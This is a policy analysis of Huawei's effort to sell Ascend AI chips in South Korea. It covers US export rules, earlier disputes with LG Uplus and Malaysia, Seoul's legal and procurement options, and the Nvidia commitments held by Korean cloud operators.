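Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since it was founded, resigned on 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released the rule. Reuters reported that he had admitted to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. US intelligence suspects the executive, Alice Huang, of being a Chinese spy, according to a *New York Times* report cited by AP. Megaspeed had faced accusations of illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China. The company said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports.

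*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), a Nextgov article, is introduced as a report on the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably did affect the timing, since Reuters described the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

It is less likely to explain the content. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster says that observers generally anticipated some of the changes. Bessent said that his department and several others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list, but that Commerce had held this up. Such a complicated rule would also be hard to draft in four days.

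The affair matters to Korean buyers mainly because it may have changed who controls export policy. BIS normally writes its own rules, but it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one and directed its release. Kessler, who would oversee any case about Ascend chips, is also under pressure from Congress. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) announced letters asking Kessler and Huang to appear. Huang gave an interview to two House committees on 1 December, and Moolenaar afterwards called him "very naive" about China.

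BIS has no known case against a foreign user of Ascends, but that may change if officials outside the Commerce Department now push it to be stricter. Penalizing a Huawei distributor would be a fairly easy way to look tough on China without cutting Nvidia's sales, though it would cause a quarrel with an ally. It is too early to assume that Commerce has lost control, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick travelled to China with Trump, which Reuters took as a sign that he still had the president's support.

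### LG Uplus and Huawei's network equipment

The United States has tried before to stop a Korean company from buying Huawei equipment, and largely failed. Around 2013, Korea's three mobile operators were building fourth-generation (LTE) networks, with equipment mostly from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. 권 recounts that LG Uplus, the smallest of the three, added Huawei as a supplier to reduce its costs, despite security concerns.

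American officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt communications. The United States had about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and the two militaries needed reliable communications in a crisis with North Korea. In November 2013 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Robert Menendez, who chaired the Senate's intelligence and foreign relations committees, wrote to the secretaries of defence and state and the director of national intelligence about the threat to the alliance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following week that the Obama administration was privately raising its concerns with Seoul.

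LG Uplus went ahead but kept Huawei's equipment away from American bases. In February 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Korean government would also route sensitive communications over networks without Huawei equipment. These measures met the most specific American concern and let LG Uplus keep most of its savings.

The dispute returned with 5G. In 2018 SK Telecom and KT, the two larger operators, chose Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia for their new networks, while LG Uplus kept Huawei among its suppliers. It had a technical reason, because the first 5G networks relied on existing LTE equipment to set up and control each connection, which is simplest when the same manufacturer supplies both generations of equipment. Its 2013 purchase from Huawei therefore made it more expensive to switch in 2018.

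This time American officials applied much of their pressure in public:

- In May 2019, soon after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* reported that a State Department official had told Seoul to keep LG Uplus out of sensitive areas.
- In June 2019 the US ambassador, Harry Harris, warned a technology conference in Seoul that the long-term cost of an untrusted supplier could outweigh the short-term savings.
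- In June 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo praised SK Telecom and KT as "clean" operators and left out LG Uplus.
- In July 2020 Robert Strayer, a senior State Department official for communications policy, urged LG Uplus by name to move to trusted suppliers.

LG Uplus kept its Huawei equipment, and there is no known US penalty against it. The company could resist because Washington was making a request, and BIS had not told foreign operators that using a Huawei base station risked breaking American law.

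American pressure may have done more to deter other buyers. In March 2026 Financial News reported that Huawei Korea had failed to win another major customer, and that sales to its only large one had dropped 15% from 101.8 billion won at the end of 2023, which would leave about 86.5 billion won. The customer is probably LG Uplus. Other causes could explain much of this, including Samsung's strength in its home market and lower demand for equipment once an operator has finished building its 5G network.

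General Prohibition 10 puts an Ascend buyer in a weaker legal position than LG Uplus was in. The 2014 compromise would not solve that problem. A Korean company could reduce the risk of espionage by keeping its SuperPod away from military and government data, but the law makes no exception for chips that process harmless data.

In other respects the buyer would have more freedom, because it could try a few accelerators and move its work back to Nvidia if Washington objected, whereas a national mobile network takes years to replace. Switching back would become harder as the company adapted its software to CANN and bought more Huawei cabinets, just as LG Uplus's LTE equipment tied it to Huawei in 5G.

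### Malaysia's withdrawn Ascend announcement

The Malaysian case is legally closer because it involved Ascend hardware and followed the BIS guidance. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS issued the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to use Ascend-powered AI servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units planned by 2026. A Malaysian company, Skyvast, was behind the project, which would also use a DeepSeek model.

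David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded on X that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning that China could now export chips and models together. He presented the announcement as proof that the United States had to drop Biden's limits on chip exports and compete harder for foreign customers.

The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and the government had not bought any. Malaysia's trade ministry then described the project as a private initiative that the government had neither developed nor endorsed.

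The speed of the retreat suggests that Malaysia feared an American reaction, but the public evidence of pressure is limited to the new guidance and Sacks's post. No official on either side has made public a demand to cancel the project. Teo may also have mistakenly presented a private company's plan as national policy, in which case her colleagues would have had to correct her regardless of Washington's view.

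Malaysian ministers had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington, whether or not American officials mentioned them. Malaysia was negotiating over a threatened US tariff of 24%, and its growing data-centre industry needed Nvidia chips. American officials already suspected that some of those chips were going on to China.

The day after Teo's office backed down, China's commerce ministry threatened legal action over the guidance and accused the United States of depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced industries such as AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Warns of Legal Action for Enforcing U.S. Ban on Huawei Chips*. China is not known to have penalized Malaysia for withdrawing the announcement. Huawei said it had sold nothing, so it had no cancelled order to sue over.

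A private Korean company could avoid Malaysia's most obvious mistake by not announcing its purchase. The Malaysian statement provoked a reaction because a minister called the project a national first, which Sacks could use in an argument about American policy. A bank that installed one cabinet would attract less attention. Public universities and agencies would find it harder to stay quiet, since they usually buy through published tenders. Huawei would also benefit from advertising its first Korean customer, so a buyer that wants secrecy would need a confidentiality clause in the contract.

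The Malaysian case does not show what Washington would do once a customer had installed the chips, because Malaysia only retracted what it had said, and there was apparently no hardware to seize, switch off or return. A Korean customer that took delivery would create a harder problem for both governments, because BIS would have to either enforce its guidance against a company in an allied country or let other buyers see that it had not done so.

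Malaysia could face that problem first. Darth Sahara writes that the country is considering Ascend 910C chips for its data centres, although the report is second-hand and doesn't name a buyer. BIS names the 910C in its guidance, but not the Ascend 950. If a Malaysian operator installs the 910C, Korean companies would learn more about their own risk from the American response than from the events of May 2025.

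## The South Korean government's position

South Korea's government appears to have taken no public position on Huawei's plan to sell Ascend chips. Searches in Korean and English up to 6 December 2026 found no statement on the sale from the science or trade ministries, the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the presidential office or the National Assembly. Officials may have advised companies privately.

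The government's silence is consistent with the foreign ministry's position in October 2020, when Washington was pressing LG Uplus to drop Huawei's network equipment. The ministry held that private operators choose their own suppliers. No member of President Lee Jae Myung's government is known to have applied that policy to AI chips. It would be harder to defend now, because a company that chose Huawei's chips could break US law.

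### What members of parliament have asked

The closest thing to a parliamentary demand for Huawei's exclusion came in October 2025 and concerned telecoms equipment. During the National Assembly's annual audit of the science ministry, Kim Jang-gyeom linked Huawei's network equipment to security weaknesses. He urged the second vice minister, Ryu Jemyung, to prepare measures against Chinese telecoms equipment and to consider phasing out Huawei's, according to Financial News' *U.S. expands sweeping controls to Huawei subsidiaries* (2026). The newspaper calls him a ruling-party lawmaker, but he belongs to the People Power Party, which has been in opposition since June 2025. His demand is therefore weak evidence of the government's intentions, and he made it two months before Huawei Korea presented its Ascend plans.

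The next audit, in October 2026, was an obvious chance to ask about accelerators, since ETNews had reported the planned sale three months earlier. Accounts of two science committee sessons do not mention them. On 6 October, members questioned the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, about data breaches and the state programme to build Korean AI models (안 and 서, 2026, *독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"*, iNews24). On 23 October, they asked about a flaw in the PHP programming language, an alleged cover-up of hacking at LG Uplus, and tax breaks for data centres (안 and 서, 2026, *PHP 취약점부터 5G·AIDC까지*). Both articles are summaries, so they could have left out a short exchange about Huawei.

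Chinese technology did come up at the hearing on 6 October, when Lee Jeong-heon of the governing Democratic Party brought in two Chinese humanoid robots to show how far Korea was behind. He said China had 160 companies making complete humanoids, while only 53 of Korea's 2,814 AI companies made hardware of this kind (안, 2026, *국감장에 등장한 中 휴머노이드*). Bae promised to build up the Korean industry, and neither man is reported to have proposed keeping the Chinese robots out.

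### What Seoul has agreed with Washington

Since October 2025, South Korea has joined the United States in three statements that relate to AI hardware. None of them requires Seoul to keep Ascend chips out.

| Statement | Most relevant commitment | Legally binding? | Names Huawei? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Promote exports of "trusted" AI technology and enforce technology protection | No | Not in the White House summary |
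| Joint fact sheet on trade and security, November 2025 | Strengthen "economic and national security alignment" | Not a treaty | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" | No | No |

Bae and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's visit to Korea. It provides for coordinated AI exports and for strengthening "both countries' technology protections and enforcement", according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). The memorandum itself refers to "promoting the export of trusted AI technology stacks". A stack is the combination of chips, models and software that an AI service needs. The two governments also intend to explore joint export deals "across Asia and beyond", according to *AI Exports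 Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

These commitments mostly concern the two countries' exports, whereas a Korean company buying from Huawei is importing. An American official could still invoke the clause on enforcement. BIS argues that the Ascend was made with American technology without a licence, so Washington could ask Seoul to treat the chip as the product of a technology leak. Firstpost cites an official who described the deal as an agreement to tighten export controls on AI together, but the published wording is vaguer.

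The memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can end it by written notice, according to Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU to Bolster Tech and AI* (2025). Hoodline wrote the article with AI assistance, but its account fits the passages it quotes, in which the two governments only "intend" to cooperate. In February 2026 the governments agreed to set up a working group to carry out the deal, and its subjects include AI and research security (MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026)). American officials could raise the Huawei sale in the working group without making a public demand.

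The White House's November *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (2025) does not mention export controls. Its section on economic security covers duty evasion, unfair trade practices and investment screening. But it sets a 15% tariff on Korean cars, promises Korea chip tariffs no worse than those offered to a comparably large exporter, and records American approval for Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines. Korea in turn committed $350 billion of investment, $150 billion of it in shipbuilding. Because much of this has still to be carried out, the South Korean government has good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over a few Huawei cabinets.

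South Korea and the United States agreed that international procurement obligations should benefit countries that have taken on the same commitments, which could be useful to Seoul in public purchasing. China has not joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so South Korea has more freedom to turn Huawei away from a public tender than an American or Japanese supplier.

Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. Korea and six other countries adopted its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to The Korea Times (2025). Of the three texts, the declaration comes closest to describing a SuperPod. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that the signatories want to build trusted information networks, including data centres. They also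 see a need to coordinate enforcement to keep "countries or entities of concern" from gaining a hold over sensitive technology or essential infrastructure, according to the text published by NE Global in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

Washington plainly regards Huawei as such an entity. Seoul has not said whether it agrees, and the declaration leaves each government to decide. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a "non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new semiconductor policies. But a US official quoted by Asia Times said that the group commits its members to a process of cooperating on "aligning our export controls". No proposal is known for Korea to adopt a rule like General Prohibition 10 through that process, but if it did, Korean buyers would face a ban under Korean law as well as US law.

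The group has since grown and is probably less able to agree on anything so specific. After a second summit in June 2026, it had 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At that summit, Korea's vice foreign minister asked for a "stable and predictable business environment" for chip supply chains, as reported in IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit*. The request is natural for a country whose two largest chipmakers depend on yearly American licences for their factories in China.

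Korea's need for Nvidia chips probably ties it to US policy more tightly than any of these texts do. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 GPUs to Korean companies and the government, about 50,000 of them for the government. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted rules that would have required licences for almost all AI chip exports worldwide. For transfers of more than 200,000 chips, the receiving country would have had to agree to build AI data centres in the United States (Kim, *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, 2026). The rule that BIS issued in November spared Korea, but the draft showed Seoul how quickly its access to chips could become uncertain.

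### What Seoul could do under its own law

No known Korean law forbids private companies from buying Ascend chips. Kim explains that Korean export controls deal mainly with sending strategic goods abroad and with providing, transmitting or teaching controlled technology. Importing a Chinese server is none of these. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets risk-management duties for powerful AI systems but does not restrict where the hardware comes from.

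Export controls could still apply after the purchase. An owner might need a Korean permit to resell the hardware abroad, and a company might need one if its engineers gave Huawei controlled technical information while helping it fix faults in CANN. Kim notes that Korean law is unclear about remote access to computing power, which matters if Huawei's engineers in China service a machine over the network.

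Seoul would need a legal basis to stop imports altogether. The Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict trade in special circumstances, such as during a war or when treaty obligations on international peace and security require it. A non-binding memorandum with Washington would be weak grounds for using that power, and Huawei's distributors could challenge a ban in court. The National Assembly could pass a new law, but the government's supporters would have to vote openly for a ban on a Chinese company.

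The government has much more control over public buyers and over companies that want public money:

| Tool | What it covers | How it could affect Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| NIS security verification | Security products and network equipment in public bodies | Could delay or block a SuperPod, which includes Huawei networking; less clearly applies to a single card |
| Cloud security certification | Cloud services sold to public bodies | Could keep an Ascend-based service out of the public market |
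| Conditions in state tenders | Computing centres and chips that the state pays for | Could require Korean chips or set security terms that Huawei cannot meet |
| Tax relief and grants | Private data centres and AI projects | Could exclude sites that use Huawei hardware, though nobody is known to have proposed this |

The NIS, South Korea's main intelligence agency, checks equipment before public bodies put it into service. It can therefore discourage a purchase without publishing a list of banned companies. A city government or public university that asked about a SuperPod might not get approval. The South Korean government would avoid an announcement that could anger the Chinese government, but other buyers would be left unsure of the policy.

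Cloud companies need a separate certificate, under the Cloud Security Assurance Program, to sell to public bodies. In 2025 the programme had three levels, based on how sensitive the customer's data was. Assessors examine how the operator protects and separates data, and the programme is not known to bar any brand of accelerator. An operator with both public and private customers could put its Ascend chips in a separate zone for private customers only.

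Seoul cannot easily tighten this certification for all suppliers to restrict Huawei, because American cloud companies have long complained that the programme shuts them out. In the November fact sheet, Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on digital services. New requirements would therefore have to single out Chinese suppliers or risks specific to them, which would make the policy visible again.

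The government can set the terms for state-funded computing centres, but it still needs companies willing to accept them. Its original tender for a National AI Computing Centre required half of the accelerators to be Korean by 2030. Two rounds in 2025 attracted no bidders, and companies made clear that they did not want the state to choose their chips. The government then dropped the requirement, along with other unpopular terms, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, applied. Samsung SDS is unlikely to buy from Huawei in any case, given what Samsung could lose if it angered the US government.

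### Public support for Korean accelerators

The government wants Korean companies to rely less on Nvidia. Huawei makes the same case to buyers, but the government is turning to AMD and Korean chipmakers instead. The science ministry has signed a partnership with AMD to explore systems that combine AMD's processors with Korean NPUs, with the stated aim of moving Korea "beyond a single-vendor approach". Because the ministry can offer buyers these alternatives, it has little need to defend a purchase from Huawei.

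The two best-known Korean AI chip designers are Rebellions, which merged with SK Telecom's chip company Sapeon in 2024, and FuriosaAI. Both concentrate on inference. In December 2022 the science ministry announced K-Cloud, a plan to spend 826.2 billion won by 2030 to support such companies. The ministry wanted Korean chips to have 80% of the country's data-centre market by then. That target now looks unachievable, as Nvidia held 80 to 90% of the accelerator market in 2026.

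Korean AI chips have begun to sell on a small scale. At a forum in June 2026, the ministry said that they had entered full-scale mass production and had won export contracts worth 46.1 billion won (about $33 million at 1,400 won to the dollar), according to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic AI Semiconductors Enter Full-Scale Mass Production and Commercialization*. Huawei would take in the same amount by selling roughly 1,650 Ascend 950DTs at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, which is fewer chips than two 1,024-chip SuperPods contain. One large Huawei sale in Korea could therefore match the value of all the export contracts the ministry reported.

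Korean chips compare well with Huawei's on specifications. Rebellions' Rebel-Quad, unveiled in 2025, has a published FP8 speed of 2 petaflops, twice that announced for the Ascend 950PR, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second, three times the 950PR's. FuriosaAI's RNGD is slower, at about 0.5 petaflops, but it is rated at 180 watts and offers about twice the FP8 speed per watt of Huawei's Atlas 350 card. Rebellions and FuriosaAI can also legally buy HBM from Korean manufacturers.

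Huawei has an advantage over start-ups because it can spread its development costs over far more chips. It also sells whole systems, whereas start-ups usually depend on partners for the network, storage and cabinets.

The Korean chip designers are looking for the same customers as Huawei, those willing to leave Nvidia to save money. There are few of them because switching takes so much work. A customer that has moved to Huawei's CANN software is unlikely to move again two years later for a Korean chip. The Korean designers would lose that sale, along with the fault reports and reference sites that would help them win the next one.

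The ministry has started to address buyers' doubts. It supports K-Perf, a performance index that gives customers objective data on Korean chips. In June it announced that the chips had met standards set by companies on the buying side. Good test results will help less if Huawei is willing to sell at a loss to get established. Korea could then open an anti-dumping case, but it would need evidence of Huawei's normal prices, which is hard to find because so few are published.

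Public demand for computing may be large enough for several suppliers. Seoul began distributing the first part of a national pool of 10,000 GPUs in March 2026, according to Kim. It also aims to have 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, with 550 trillion won of private investment, as Bae's ministry was reminded at the audit on 23 October. That could run almost 3.9 million chips at 2.17 kilowatts each, the figure Shan and colleagues use for Nvidia's B200. Even a tenth of that number would be far more than Korean designers are known to have sold. If the target is real, data-centre builders will press Seoul not to rule out any supplier.

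### Exclude Huawei, leave it to companies, or use it as leverage?

Kim Jang-gyeom is the clearest Korean advocate of excluding Huawei, though he has argued only for excluding its telecoms equipment. He pointed out that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan had restricted new Huawei equipment, and argued that Korea should follow if that was the global trend. His reasoning partly applies to accelerators, because Huawei would supply the software updates and perhaps the maintenance engineers for a machine that might hold a bank's customer records or a manufacturer's designs.

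However, the security risk is easier to contain in a cluster than in a mobile network. A company can cut a cluster off from the internet, inspect updates before installing them and keep sensitive data elsewhere, whereas a phone network has to carry everybody's calls. On security grounds alone, the case for keeping Ascend out of defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure is therefore stronger than the case for banning every private purchase. Industrial policy gives Seoul another reason for a wider ban, but shutting out Huawei would do little to help Rebellions or FuriosaAI if customers then bought from Nvidia.

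China's likely reaction is the strongest argument against a formal ban. China bought about $133 billion of Korean goods in 2024, slightly more than the United States did, and chips were among the most important. Korean politicians remember 2017, when Beijing restricted group tourism to Korea and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets run by Lotte, a retailer that had provided land for an American missile-defence battery. A public ban on Huawei would give Beijing a similar grievance, and Samsung and SK hynix have factories in China that are much harder to replace than Lotte's stores.

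But the government's silence shifts some of that risk to companies. A Korean buyer that refuses Huawei because of the US guidance could be accused in China of carrying out a foreign sanction. If Korean law forbade the purchase, the buyer could say it was obeying its own government, and Beijing would have to take up the matter with Seoul. However, a ban would put the country's trade as a whole at risk.

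Seoul's stated policy in the 5G dispute was to leave the choice to companies, and in practice it does the same now. Data-centre operators have an interest in keeping that choice. A semiconductor industry source told 권 that companies were rushing to secure accelerators because they feared falling behind in AI if they bought too slowly. The argument for letting buyers decide is that they know their own workloads and exposure to the United States better than a ministry does.

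That policy lets one company make a purchase that could harm others. If Washington responded by delaying licences for Korean chipmakers or reopening tariff terms, the buyer would not pay for the damage. Small companies may also not know about General Prohibition 10. The trade ministry could reduce this problem without banning anything by publishing an explanation of the US rule and asking BIS how it applies to particular transactions. Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no such explanation.

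Huawei has made the case for using the Ascend as bargaining power by presenting it as a second option beyond Nvidia. No Korean minister or member of parliament is known to have endorsed the idea. A credible alternative might get a large customer a lower price or earlier delivery from Nvidia, but Nvidia also knows about the US rule and can guess that most large Korean companies will not risk breaking it. Asking Huawei for a serious offer is also legally delicate, since the EAR prohibit negotiations that facilitate a violation. A buyer could actually carry out a threat to switch to AMD or the Korean designers.

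The Korean government could try the same tactic on Washington by hinting that it would tolerate Huawei unless American chips came on better terms. The United States wants allies to use its technology, so the hint would get attention, but Trump's administration might respond with tariffs or with the chip licences it drafted in March. Seoul would be risking the terms it won in November 2025 to gain leverage from a product it does not want Korean companies to depend on.

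## What distributors, cloud operators and other buyers have done

The Ascend 950 still has no publicly known buyer in South Korea, and most of the large companies Huawei would want as customers have announced big plans to use Nvidia's chips. General web searches up to 6 December 2026 found no statement about Ascend from Naver Cloud, KT, SK Telecom, LG Uplus, Kakao, NHN Cloud or Samsung SDS. The searches did not cover public tenders or company filings, so they could have missed an unpublicised purchase.

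A sales effort can go on for years without producing a customer, so the table separates it from the stages that might follow.

| Stage | Evidence in Korea up to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sales effort | Huawei Korea's head said on 24 November that selling was under way |
| Customer trial | None found |
| Customer contract | None found |
| Delivery | One second-hand report, on the Russian site iXBT, which names no recipient |
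| Running system | None found |

Even if the delivery report is right, it does not prove a sale, because Huawei could have sent the hardware to a distributor for training or demonstrations. The supply talks that Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025 are also weak evidence of a sale, because Huawei Korea's head, Winston Jiang, still named no customer eleven months later.

### SK Shieldus and Hansol PNS

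Two Korean companies, SK Shieldus and Hansol PNS, reportedly have agreements to distribute Ascend products, but searches found no confirmation or denial from either. ETNews began its July report by calling the distributor agreements complete, but later wrote only that Huawei was understood to have picked two companies, including its existing partner SK Shieldus. Hansol PNS was named by Tom's Hardware, which credits ETNews.

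Hansol PNS is a plausible choice because it already distributes Huawei products. The company, Hansol Group's IT affiliate, signed an agreement with Huawei Korea on 10 February 2023 to supply storage and networking equipment, according to Oh in *Korea Huawei Partners with Hansol PNS to Supply Enterprise Products*. Kim Hyung-jun, the head of its IT services division, said then that Huawei could supply good equipment reliably despite uncertain supply chains, and that the deal would help Hansol PNS diversify. The same reasons could lead a distributor to sell Huawei's accelerators while Nvidia's are scarce.

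Huawei later gave Hansol PNS an award for technical support and regular training, according to VentureSquare's *Hansol PNS wins Huawei's 'Best Technology and Education Support Partner Award'* (2025). The technical training that 정 reported for Ascend would therefore extend work the company already does. The company would still need new skills, because installing storage systems does not involve moving AI models from CUDA to CANN. If Hansol PNS finds Ascend customers, the first might be manufacturers buying a few cards or a server, since it supplies IT systems to the paper, electronics and chemical industries.

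SK Shieldus sells security services, including protection against hacking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that the research firm IDC had named it a leader among managed security providers in the Asia-Pacific region (Jung (2026), in *SK Shieldus named leader in IDC security assessment*). Managed security providers monitor customers' systems for them, so SK Shieldus has contacts in many companies' IT departments. This role also makes Ascend an awkward product for it to sell, because it would be advising security customers who worry about Chinese hardware to install some.

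SK Group may not control SK Shieldus. The Swedish investment company EQT bought about 68% of it in 2023, leaving about 32% with SK Square, an investment company in the group, though the stakes may have changed since. Ownership matters because another SK company, SK hynix, needs American licences for its Chinese factories. If SK is only a minority shareholder, American officials would have less reason to blame the group for what SK Shieldus sells, though they might ignore the distinction.

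A distribution agreement does not show that anyone wants the product, because distributors can sign one, train their staff and prepare a price list before they order any stock.

### Huawei's existing Korean customers

Huawei already sells a good deal of equipment in Korea besides the storage that LG and Samsung use. According to Jiang, as reported by 방, Kakao, which runs Korea's most popular messaging app, makes large-scale use of equipment from Huawei's power business, which includes lithium batteries. Huawei is also a main supplier of 5G base stations in the Seoul area. Jiang also mentioned progress this year involving Naver, but on consumer devices, which Huawei has only just begun to sell officially in Korea. Jiang gave no sums, and 방 quotes none of these customers.

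The list is a poor guide to who might buy AI chips. Storage systems exchange data with servers through standard protocols, so a company can usually replace Huawei's with another brand's by copying the data across. Batteries do not handle the customer's data. An accelerator is harder to adopt because engineers have to adapt and check the software that runs on it. It is also the only one of these products that the US government has told the world to presume illegal.

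Kakao uses Huawei's power equipment, but the accelerators it is known to have ordered are Nvidia's. Buying Huawei's power equipment is therefore weak evidence that a company will also buy its accelerators.

SK Telecom is another example of how a satisfied Huawei customer can refuse the company's next product, especially once the politics have changed. In February 2017 Huawei (2017) announced that its equipment was running on SK Telecom's backbone, the high-capacity network that carries traffic between cities. The following year SK Telecom left Huawei out of its 5G network.

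### Nvidia's promise of 260,000 GPUs

Huawei is entering a market where Nvidia already has large supply commitments. In October 2025, Nvidia (2025) promised Korea more than 260,000 GPUs, with about 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor, and 60,000 for Naver Cloud. Nvidia estimated that this would raise the country's total from 65,000 to over 300,000, according to Economist Korea.

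These numbers include plans as well as orders. Nvidia wrote that SK Group was "designing" a data centre that "can host" over 50,000 GPUs, so that figure is the data centre's planned capacity. The companies did not disclose a timetable or how much they would invest, according to Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea's AI future with 260,000 Blackwell processors*.

The best-documented deliveries are from a smaller government purchase of about 13,000 GPUs. The first of these had arrived by 1 December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* (2025). The newspaper treats this purchase as separate from the 260,000 GPUs promised, but Nvidia called it the initial deployment of infrastructure that would grow to 50,000 government GPUs. If Nvidia is right, the government's first deliveries count towards the 260,000. It is unclear how many of the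 rest have arrived.

The government purchase also gives a rough idea of what a working Nvidia system costs in Korea. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, puts the budget at 1.46 trillion won, or about $1.1 billion. That is roughly $85,000 per GPU, about twice the $40,000 that Epoch AI uses for the newer B300. The difference presumably pays for servers, networking and other equipment. A quotation for a complete SuperPod is therefore best compared with the cost of a complete Nvidia system, since comparing it with the price of the chips alone would make Huawei look too expensive.

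By mid-2026 Korean companies had announced much larger projects. TechRepublic's *South Korea’s AI Push Leans on Nvidia Infrastructure* (2026) warns that these depend on land, power, cooling and chip supplies that the companies have not fully explained. Delays would give Huawei a chance to win business. But switching to Ascend would not solve a site's power shortage, because Cunningham estimates that it needs about as much energy as Nvidia's GB300 for the same inference work.

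### What the cloud operators run and have ordered

The seven operators differ widely in how much they have disclosed. Most of the numbers in the table's middle column are for GPUs from the government purchase, some of which may have arrived after December 2025.

| Operator | Running, or allocated in the government purchase | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 Nvidia H200s | Over 60,000 Nvidia GPUs; early access to AMD's MI455X |
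| SK Telecom | A cluster of Nvidia B200s, running since August 2025 | Over 2,000 Nvidia RTX Pro 6000s; a site of up to 2 gigawatts |
| KT | No figure found | Work with the Korean designer Rebellions, announced in 2022 |
| LG Uplus | No figure found | Network research with Nvidia |
| Kakao | 2,424 Nvidia B200s | Part of the government's 50,000 GPUs |
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 Nvidia B200s | Part of the government's 50,000 GPUs |
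| Samsung SDS | No figure found | National AI Computing Centre, which is to receive Nvidia GPUs |

**Naver** has financial as well as hardware ties to Nvidia. In July 2026 Naver (2026) announced a $10 billion project to expand its data centre in the city of Sejong from an initial 55 megawatts of Nvidia systems to 200. The investment company Brookfield will provide up to $9 billion and Nvidia $1 billion. Nvidia (2026) gives a target date of 2028 and says the finished site will have roughly 100,000 GPUs. These will be mostly or entirely from its Vera Rubin generation, the successor to the Blackwell chips that companies are installing now. Naver is also basing its own language models on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Nvidia seems unlikely to welcome Huawei cabinets at a site it is helping to fund.

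Naver has chosen AMD as a second supplier. Under an agreement AMD (2026) announced in March, Naver Cloud gets early access to the MI455X accelerator, and the two companies will adapt Naver's software to ROCm, AMD's programming platform. Early access is not an order, and AMD gave no quantity. But the agreement weakens Huawei's offer of a "second option", because Naver can get one from AMD without the legal risk and has already assigned engineers to the work.

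**SK Telecom** has disclosed more than the others about how it chooses hardware. It opened its Haein cluster on 1 August 2025 and rents the GPUs to customers, including developers in the government's programme to build Korean AI models. The server manufacturer Supermicro (2026) says SK Telecom picked Nvidia's B200 based on test results and benchmarks. SK Telecom also wanted air-cooled servers that would fit into an existing data centre without building work, and Supermicro saved weeks by testing complete servers in advance.

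Huawei would have trouble meeting those requirements in its first months in Korea. It has no known Korean installation to show a customer, and most of the available performance figures come from Huawei or from Chinese companies that use its chips. SK Telecom would also need to adapt the software that divides Haein among customers. SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) states that this software can handle different types of processor, but lists NVLink, InfiniBand and RoCEv2 as examples of connections, not Huawei's UnifiedBus.

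SK Telecom's planned cloud for manufacturers will start with over 2,000 Nvidia RTX Pro 6000s, according to CRN Asia's *Why is Nvidia betting big on South Korea with 260,000 GPU deployments*. Epoch AI considers that Nvidia card the closest match to the Ascend 950PR. Huawei could still win such an order on price, but Nvidia's card runs CUDA and customers don't need legal advice to buy it.

SK Group's largest plan is still at the letter-of-intent stage. In July 2026 it signed letters with Nvidia for a partnership worth over $500 billion, including a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts for SK Telecom, with the first site due in 2027 (Nvidia (2026)). At the 2 kilowatts per GPU implied by Naver's plan, 2 gigawatts would power about a million GPUs. The letters also cover memory from SK hynix, so SK Group wants Nvidia as a customer as well as a supplier. Buying from Huawei could put its relationship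 with Nvidia at risk, and that relationship is worth far more.

**KT and LG Uplus** look like better prospects for Huawei because neither has a known share of the 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's announcement mentions them only as partners in research on mobile networks. But KT's public comments have been friendly to Nvidia. Bae Soon-min, its chief responsible AI officer, said the investment "deserves full support" (Jo (2025), in *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea’s AI ambitions*). KT also wants to earn money by selling AI services to other businesses, so it would have to persuade those businesses and their lawyers to accept Ascend.

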